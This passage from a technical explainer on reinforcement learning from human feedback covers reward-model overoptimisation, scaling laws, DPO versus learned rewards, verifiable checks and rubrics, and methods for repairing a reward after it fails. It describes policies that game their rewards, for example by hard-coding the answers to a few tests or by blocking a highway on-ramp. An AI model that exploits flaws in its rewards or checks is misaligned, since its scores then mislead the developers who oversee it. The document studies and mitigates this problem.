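Laidlaw and colleagues also point out that a learned reward should count as a correlated proxy if it generalises well to new data from the policy that produced its training data. Good held-out accuracy is evidence that it does, and so is a reason to expect some benefit from light optimisation, but it doesn't rule out reward hacking.

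### Measuring the rise and fall

To find where the peak lies for language models, researchers need to know the true reward at every stage of optimisation. Asking people would take a very large number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a gold reward model in their place in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They trained other reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised against each one with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning while tracking the gold score.

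They plotted the gain in gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and fitted a curve for each method:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

α describes how useful the reward model is at first, and β how quickly its errors catch up. Each method has its own values. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, the gain peaks at 1 when d is 2, a KL divergence of 4. It returns to zero when d is 4, a KL divergence of 16. Whatever the values, the best-of-n curve returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the reinforcement-learning curve at about 7.4 times.

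Best-of-n seldom gets that far. Its KL divergence is about log n − 1 for large n, so reaching 4 takes about 150 responses per prompt and reaching 16 takes about 24 million. Reinforcement learning avoids this exponential growth, since each update can move the policy further with roughly the same amount of compute.

Gao and colleagues found that policies could reach higher gold scores when optimised against reward models that were larger or trained on more comparisons. The fitted α and β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model but less regularly with the amount of data. A developer therefore couldn't use the curves to predict how much more optimisation a reward model could bear if it were trained on, say, ten times as many comparisons.

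*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later found the same shape in DPO and similar methods, which don't train a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in d did about as well. Correcting for response length changed the balance between KL divergence and win rate, but it didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Developers therefore can't avoid overoptimisation just by skipping the reward model.

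### How far do more comparisons go?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, take up the question about data. They propose that the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy is allowed.

Their theory treats the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It places two separate limits on the gain:

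- **The KL limit.** A policy that can move only K from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards can gain at most σ × √(2K). Quadrupling K at most doubles the gain, which explains why the gain at first grows with the square root of the KL divergence.
- **The data limit.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the learner has no reason to prefer any other response to the average. If a fraction p of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt, the learner can at best find the best of about 2pM responses. The expected gain from that is at most σ × √(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

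The second limit grows very slowly. If every compared response is relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. The theory also gives a rough rule for setting the KL budget, K, close to log(pM). With 300,000 comparisons, that would be about 12.6 if all of them were relevant and 8.0 if 1% were. The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows p for a real dataset. The paper describes p as a stylised measure of how well comparisons generalise from one prompt to another.

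To test how the amount of data matters, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. They then searched among 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any n. The table shows how well four formulas fitted these peaks for the smallest reward model. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

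| Peak gain grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. For the two larger models, √log M fitted significantly better than log M when the labels had no noise. For the smallest model, the results don't show which of the two is right, though log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels. Under either formula, each tenfold increase in comparisons gives a developer only a modest further gain.

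The experiment supports the data limit better than the rule for the KL budget. Best-of-8192 has a KL divergence of only about 8, so the search couldn't reach the 12.6 that the rule would allow with 300,000 relevant comparisons. The experiment also tested a reweighted version of the 8,192 responses, which approximates the best policy under a KL penalty, but it didn't train a policy. The paper lists policy training and human preferences as future work.

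Their theory also explains a plateau more directly than a fall. Limited data explains why the gains stop, but a fall requires the reward model to score some responses too highly and the policy to be able to reach them. Their proof that the limits are nearly achievable uses a reward model that gives each response its expected true reward given the comparisons. A response that never appeared in a comparison therefore gets the average score, and optimising such a model further can't lower the expected true reward. Neural networks don't default to the average score on unfamiliar responses, as the high scores for the spinning arm showed.

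### Refitting the reward model as the policy moves

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a reward model that can't represent the true reward. Such a model must be wrong on some responses, and ordinary fitting makes it most accurate on those the starting policy gives most often. Training then moves the policy towards other responses, on which the model may be less accurate. Even unlimited comparisons from the starting policy don't fix this, because the model is still fitted to that policy's responses.

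Their method fits the reward model again to the same comparisons but gives each pair a new weight:

weight = (new probability of the first response / old probability) × (new probability of the second response / old probability)

A pair counts nine times as much if the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to give each of its two responses, and a ninth as much if it is a third as likely to give each. In principle, this weighting lets the old comparisons replace comparisons of the current policy's responses, without new labels.

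The idea worked in a small simulation. The policy chose a point on a plane, the true reward was a bumpy surface, and the reward model was a network with four hidden units, too few to fit all the bumps. The reward model ranked pairs of the policy's choices accurately at first, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then declined. After 200,000 samples, the researchers refitted the reward model with the new weights, which made it accurate near the current policy again. Three rounds of this brought the policy close to the best point, while ordinary PPO with a single reward model stalled.

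Reweighting can't add information that the dataset lacks. If the worst of the 1,000 responses never appeared in a comparison, no pair's weight could be raised to correct its score. Large weights also make the fit depend on a few pairs, so the guarantee that Ackermann and colleagues prove gets weaker as the largest weight grows.

They then tested the method on language models, using preferences from an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each score below is how often the gold model preferred the trained policy's response to a reference response. The corrected version had three rounds.

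| Task | Policy | Ordinary training | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia, 2.8 billion | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia, 6.9 billion | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat | Pythia, 1 billion | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and each other row is from a single run. In a further test, GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward model for both labelling the comparisons and judging the results, and the score rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The extra fitting increased the total training time by about a fifth.

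It is less clear that better accuracy caused these gains. The method also changes the KL penalty. In each new round, the penalty measures distance from the policy at the end of the previous round instead of from the original policy, which lets the policy travel further overall. Ackermann and colleagues separated the two changes with the smallest Pythia model on summaries:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
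| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| Original reward model, new reference for the KL penalty | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained over three rounds, with no change to the reward model. Each figure here comes from a single run, and scores in the three-run comparison typically varied by two or three points, so some of the remaining difference may be noise.

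The reweighting was also much weaker in the language-model experiments than in the formula. To stop a few pairs from dominating, the researchers raised each weight to the power of 0.001, so a pair that should count a million times as much as another counts only about 1.4% more. They report that accuracy fell and was then restored only for the small simulation, so the language-model results don't show whether such mild reweighting made the reward model more accurate on the policy's new responses.

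The comparison does show that the original reward model could bear more optimisation than the original penalty allowed. Weakening the penalty alone also improved ordinary PPO, but by less than the full method did. Limiting how far the policy moves in each round may work better than weakly penalising its distance from the starting policy throughout training, although the researchers tuned the penalty only for ordinary PPO and ran these comparisons once. A KL divergence that is too high for one training procedure may therefore be safe for another, even with the same reward model.

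## Should policies be trained on learned reward models at all?

Training on a learned reward model makes most sense when no program can check the answer and the policy is likely to write responses unlike the ones people compared. Otherwise, a developer may do better to train on the comparisons directly, use the reward model only to choose among finished outputs, or replace it with a program that checks the answer.

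The effect of a mistake in the learned reward depends on which option is used. In the earlier example, the mistake is that the reward model gives its highest score to the worst of 1,000 equally likely responses.

| Option | What happens to the mistake |
|---|---|
| Train on the reward model | The policy learns to write the bad response, and under heavy optimisation may write little else |
| Train on the comparisons directly | There is no separate model to make the mistake, but wrong or missing comparisons distort the policy itself |
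| Select outputs with the reward model | Best-of-16 returns the bad response at most 1.6% of the time, and the policy doesn't change |
| Use a verifiable check | The mistake disappears with the reward model, but the policy can exploit any gap in the check |

Best-of-n can't make a response more than n times as likely, because the policy has to write the response before the reward model can pick it. However, the system has to generate n responses for every one it returns. Similarly, if a developer filters out the lower-scoring half of the outputs, no response can become more than twice as likely. These limits hold only while the policy stays the same. If the developer trains the policy on the selected responses and then selects again, the effect of the reward model's mistakes can grow with each round.

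The options can be combined. Frick and colleagues used reward models to choose the pairs for DPO, so their policies could still learn the reward models' mistakes.

### How DPO works

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which a response's new probability is proportional to its old one times exp(η × reward). DPO uses this formula in reverse, with β in place of 1/η, so a larger β means a stronger penalty. For any policy, it works out the reward under which that policy would be the best one:

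implicit reward = β × log(new probability / old probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two responses' rewards, so the prompt term cancels. Putting the implicit rewards into the ordinary pairwise loss gives

loss = −log σ(β × log(new / old probability of the preferred response) − β × log(new / old probability of the rejected response))

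where σ is the logistic function. A developer can minimise this loss on a fixed set of comparisons without fitting a reward model or sampling from the policy.

Suppose β is 0.1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the implicit rewards differ by 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.626. For the predicted probability of the preference to reach 0.82, as in the driving example at the start, the preferred response's ratio would have to be about 3.3 million times the rejected one's. With β at 0.5, it would have to be only 20 times as large.

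DPO still contains a reward, expressed through the policy's own probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. That term changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. DPO also keeps the assumption that a single reward explains people's choices.

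The implicit reward can be wrong in ways the loss doesn't show. If training halves the probability of the preferred response and cuts that of the rejected one to an eighth, the loss is again 0.626. Both responses are now less likely, and the lost probability has gone to responses that may not appear in any comparison. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes more generally that a direct method may have to extrapolate beyond its comparisons, just as a reward model does. The DPO policies that overoptimised in the 2024 scaling study fit this description.

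*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that DPO is especially prone to favouring long responses and overfitting wrong labels, which it attributes to the lack of a separate reward model to smooth out the noise.

Newer direct methods interpret preferences differently. Kim, Cho and colleagues argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) that people judge an unfinished solution by where they expect it to lead. A reader may prefer one of two half-finished proofs because it is on the right track, even though neither has earned any reward yet. A model that adds up the reward earned so far can't explain that preference. Their method, RePO, scores each step by how far its likely outcome falls short of the best available one, and updates the policy without a separate reward model. They report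 consistent gains on mathematical reasoning and human preference data.

### Why a separate reward model can help

In theory, a separate reward model should add nothing, because it learns from the same comparisons as DPO and its scores for new responses contain no new information about what people want. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that DPO and training a policy on a reward model give the same policy if the optimisation is perfect and the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards.

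They then tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, keeping the two approaches as similar as possible. The reward model and the DPO policy started from the same language model and were trained on the same comparisons. In the version with a reward model, the policy generated 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked became a new pair for DPO. Both versions updated the policy using DPO with the same settings and differed only in the pairs they trained on.

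The version with the reward model won more often, with GPT-4o as the judge and three seeds per method. The result didn't depend on extra training steps. A round of reward-model training with no new human answers also improved a policy that had already finished ordinary DPO.

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations:

- **More data.** They had the policy write summaries for further posts and the reward model label them, which nearly tripled the training set. The policy hardly improved.
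- **More varied comparisons.** They replaced the human comparisons with GPT-4o's judgments of summaries from the starting policy alone. Starting from that policy, training with the reward model only matched ordinary DPO. But it still improved a policy that had already been through DPO.
- **Better judgment.** A separate reward model predicted held-out preferences better than a reward built from a policy's probabilities, and DPO's implicit reward did worst. As n grew, best-of-n results followed the same order.

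They favour the explanation that judging an output is easier to learn than producing one. In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to recognise a path that reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right turn at every junction. If a simple reward explains the comparisons, the policy search can focus on policies that do well under simple rewards, rather than every policy that fits the comparisons.

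As evidence, Swamy and colleagues report that reward models much smaller than the policy did nearly as well at best-of-n as ones of the same size, and that much larger ones did no better. We would expect this if judging summaries is easy, but it could also mean that the comparisons limited all the reward models, whatever their size. They claim only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the others.

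For a developer, the result with already-trained policies may matter most. After DPO, the policy writes summaries that may not resemble those in the original comparisons. A reward model can score these summaries, which a fixed dataset can't do, but an unreliable reward model also does the most damage when it scores them.

### Extra cost and mixed comparisons

A separate reward model has to be good enough to outweigh the drawbacks of training a policy on it. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists the usual objections. Reinforcement learning can be unstable, needs fresh samples for every update, and may require several large models in memory at once. The policy can also exploit flaws in the reward model, which is an imperfect substitute for human preferences.

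*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) cites two studies from 2024 in which PPO with a reward model beat DPO after careful tuning. It also concludes that DPO trains more stably and needs less tuning. A team that can do only a few training runs may therefore get a better policy from DPO, even if PPO could eventually score higher.

More recent results are mixed. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares DPO with an objective it labels "direct reward", which presumably means training on a reward score instead of on pairs. Both used HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot replies. The table shows how often each trained policy beat the original chat model, excluding ties. In the "Examples first" rows, the model was first trained on example replies (supervised fine-tuning).

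| Model | Starting point | Before further training | DPO | Direct reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Original chat model | – | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen | Examples first | 79.0% | 82.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemma | Original chat model | – | 47.1% | 68.4% |
| Gemma | Examples first | 50.1% | 54.2% | 75.9% |

Direct reward did better in three of the four cases. In the fourth, it made the fine-tuned Qwen model worse, while DPO improved it slightly. The paper warns that each method was compared with a common opponent, not directly with the other method. Ties also make some figures less informative. For Gemma trained with DPO from the original chat model, 507 of the 800 comparisons were ties, so the 47.1% comes from the other 293.

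### Robots without a reward model

DPO suits text because adding a word to a response has only one possible result. A walking robot may slip, so one trajectory may be better than another only because of luck. DPO also needs both trajectories to start from the same state, and a person may have to watch both in full.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, remove these restrictions with a method that compares short segments and trains the policy without a reward model. Each round has three steps:

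1. The current policy produces several trajectories, and the program cuts them into segments of equal length and pairs them at random.
2. Evaluators say which segment in each pair is better. If 41 out of 50 choose the first, the share is 0.82, and reversing the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward difference of about 1.5.
3. The program makes the actions in the better segments more likely, in proportion to these differences, and limits the size of each update.

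The evaluators also have to guess what will happen after a segment ends. With very short segments, the result depends heavily on that guess, while long segments give fewer comparisons for the same viewing time. Assmus and colleagues prove an error bound that reflects this trade-off. In a simulated running task, the best segment length increased with total viewing time, as the bound predicts.

An experiment on three simulated robots compared SP3O with three other methods that have no reward model, using 100 runs per result. For each robot, SP3O beat all three methods on the longest tasks with at least one of the segment lengths tried. This comparison favours SP3O a little, because trying three segment lengths gave it three chances to win on each robot.

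The number of answers SP3O uses is a bigger problem. One comparison method, an online version of DPO, used 45 pairs in each of 100 updates, with 50 simulated answers per pair, for a total of 225,000 answers. SP3O showed the evaluators the same number of time steps, but in shorter segments. With 1,000-step trajectories and 50-step segments, that means 20 times as many pairs and 4.5 million answers. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons per robotics task, because their reward model could score new behaviour without further human input. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to get throughout training.

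They also trained a language model to write less toxic text. SP3O beat online DPO and performed about as well as P3O. When the model wrote longer passages during training, SP3O reduced toxicity faster, while the other two methods reduced it more slowly. But the preferences came from Detoxify, a learned model that scores text for toxicity, so a policy could learn Detoxify's mistakes even though SP3O has no reward model of its own. Neither experiment included a method with a reward model, so they don't show whether removing the reward model improves the policy.

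### Checks, rubrics and a learned reward at the end

A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the result, such as by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running tests on code. Unlike a reward model, the program doesn't have to estimate a score for an unfamiliar response, but its checks can still be incomplete. If a function has to sort any list and the tests contain only three lists, a policy can earn full reward by hard-coding the three answers.

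A rubric is a list of requirements, such as "gives the refund deadline" or "uses fewer than 100 words", that a language model checks one by one. Rubrics can cover tasks that an ordinary program can't check, but the language model may misread a requirement, and the policy isn't rewarded for anything the rubric leaves out.

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, describe how a team at Amazon used all three kinds of reward to train an open language model with 106 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, the model went through seven stages of reinforcement learning:

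| Stage | Source of the reward | Example of a test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Verifiable answers | Science questions (GPQA) | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Coding | Verifiable results | Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Instruction following | Language-model judge with a rubric | Precise instructions (IFBench) | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| General agent | Rules that check the outcome | Retail customer service (Tau2-Retail) | 74.0 | 83.8 |
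| Coding agent | Software tests | Repairs to real code (SWE-bench Verified) | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Search agent | Language-model judge | Hard web searches (BrowseComp) | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| Open-ended quality | Learned reward model | Difficult prompts (Arena-Hard v2) | 83.1 | 89.1 |

The gains aren't comparable between rows because the tests differ, but the table does show how much of the work no longer needs a reward model trained on preferences. Even in customer service, which Kim and colleagues list as hard to verify, a program can check whether an agent changed the right order, though it can't as easily check whether the agent was polite.

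Chang and colleagues put the rewards that are easiest to exploit near the end of training, so that the policy spends less time on them. They used the rubric earlier because the model could already follow instructions fairly well, which left little room to exploit the judge, and they saw no serious exploitation at that stage. They say this order worked but don't claim it is the best.

They give two reasons for keeping a learned reward. Responses had become longer during earlier training without becoming correspondingly more useful, and no earlier stage had explicitly checked the final response for harmful or incoherent content. They chose reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward would apply to the policy's own responses, but they don't report a DPO run for comparison.

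The team used a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, without collecting new human answers. A length penalty lowered the scores of overlong responses, but only when those scores were above zero. That cutoff is somewhat arbitrary because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero.

This final stage raised the model's win rate by 6.0 points on difficult prompts and by 14.4 points on creative writing, from 38.6% to 53.0%. Another language model judged both tests. On creative writing, the model still scored below GLM-4.5-Air (60.3%), which the original developer built from the same base model.

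The losses were small. On the tests that the team monitored during the stage, no score changed by more than 1.3 points. The largest fall was from 85.0 to 83.75, on a set of competition maths problems. The score on Seal-0, a test of web search with conflicting results, fell further, from 54.0 to 51.4. Chang and colleagues don't attribute that fall to a particular stage. Training on the learned reward was the only stage between the two measurements, but the fall may be noise.

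The choice of prompts had a larger effect. Training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts damaged coding and instruction following, so the team removed examples with missing or degenerate replies and used the remaining 75,815 prompts. With prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset, the learned reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Prompts with complex instructions didn't work either, because the reward model couldn't reliably detect whether a response met all the requirements. A judge with a rubric had earlier produced large gains on the same kind of task.

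Testing a reward model on data like its training data may not reveal where it will fail. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studied strong language models trained as reward models on a weaker model's preference labels. Some appeared to do well on the kind of data they were trained on but did poorly on other preference datasets.

Training on public reward models can still bring large gains in ordinary chat. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on another Skywork reward model won 79.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark. The win rate was 80.9% after correcting for response length, so longer answers don't explain the result. But the study compares two reinforcement-learning algorithms, so it doesn't show whether a direct method would have done as well.

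### Repairing a reward after it fails

A developer who finds that a policy has exploited a reward doesn't have to discard the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a reward that a person has written by hand and learn a correction to add to it. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, repeats four steps:

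1. It trains a policy on the current reward.
2. It pairs that policy's trajectories with those of a reference policy, which can be mediocre.
3. It asks which trajectory in each pair is better.
4. It fits the correction to all the answers so far and adds it to the original reward.

When a person's preference contradicts the reward, it matters which score the method corrects. Suppose a racing reward gives 10 points to a car that circles through the same checkpoints forever and 6 to one that finishes the race, and a person prefers the car that finishes. The method could match this preference by raising the finishing car's score above 10 or by lowering the circling car's score below 6. But raising the finishing car's score would also reward any clumsy driving on the way to the finish.

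The method therefore adds two penalties to the usual preference loss. One discourages corrections to pairs that the original reward already ranks correctly. The other applies to pairs that the original reward ranks incorrectly and discourages changes to the preferred trajectory's reward, so the method mostly corrects the reward of the worse one. Both penalties shrink over time, which lets the method make other corrections if the original reward is wrong in a different way.

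Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks where the original reward led to bad behaviour:

| Task | Fault in the original reward | What the policy did |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Left out the political cost of lockdowns | Kept strict rules even when infections were low |
| Insulin doses | Put the cost of treatment first | Sacrificed the patient's health to save money |
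| Highway traffic | Rewarded average speed | Blocked the on-ramp so that other cars couldn't join |
| Watering tomatoes | Treated dry tomatoes as watered when the agent stood at the sprinkler | Never watered them all |

Within the allowed number of preferences, policies trained on the repaired rewards matched or beat those from every other method on all four tasks, averaged over three seeds. The other methods included learning a reward from scratch, learning a correction with the ordinary loss, and training on the faulty reward while keeping the policy close to the reference policy. The advantage was smallest on the traffic task, where learning a reward from scratch did about as well after two updates. Policies trained on the repaired rewards also outperformed the reference policy on every task.

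New policies trained on the repaired rewards with different seeds also did well. Longer training gave equal or better results on the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually worsened performance on the insulin task. The repair had fixed the faults that earlier policies exposed, and longer training probably exposed others. A developer would therefore need to repeat the comparison whenever they train the policy for longer or switch to a stronger algorithm.

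The true reward generated all the preferences, so the experiments don't show how well repair works with real people's answers. They also start from a hand-written reward with a recognisable fault, whereas a reward model learned from comparisons may make many small mistakes in unfamiliar situations, and correcting one might not affect the rest. Each round lets a policy exploit the reward before anyone corrects it, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with a real patient.

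### Choosing by task

| Task | Option to try first | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, code and actions with a recorded outcome | Verifiable check | A higher score may reflect gaps in the check |
| Instructions with many specific requirements | Rubric and a language-model judge | The gains here come from one developer's recipe |
| Chat, with good comparisons but little computing power | DPO | Results vary with the model and its starting point |
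| Chat or summaries, when the policy will move far from the compared responses | Reward model that scores new responses | The closest controlled test covers only summaries |
| Open-ended answers, when generating several is affordable | Best-of-n | Accuracy on the policy's own responses is often unknown |
| Simulated control with a rough hand-written reward | Reward repair | All the preferences were simulated |
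| Long control tasks with very cheap feedback | SP3O | No comparison with a method that has a reward model |

The advice is strongest for verifiable tasks, where a developer can inspect the check and add a test when a policy finds a shortcut. It is weakest for the choice between DPO and a reward model. Swamy and colleagues held the optimiser fixed but studied only one task, and the 2026 comparison with Qwen and Gemma found different results for the two models. Neither measured how many human comparisons each approach would need to reach the same quality, which could decide the choice for a developer who pays for each one.
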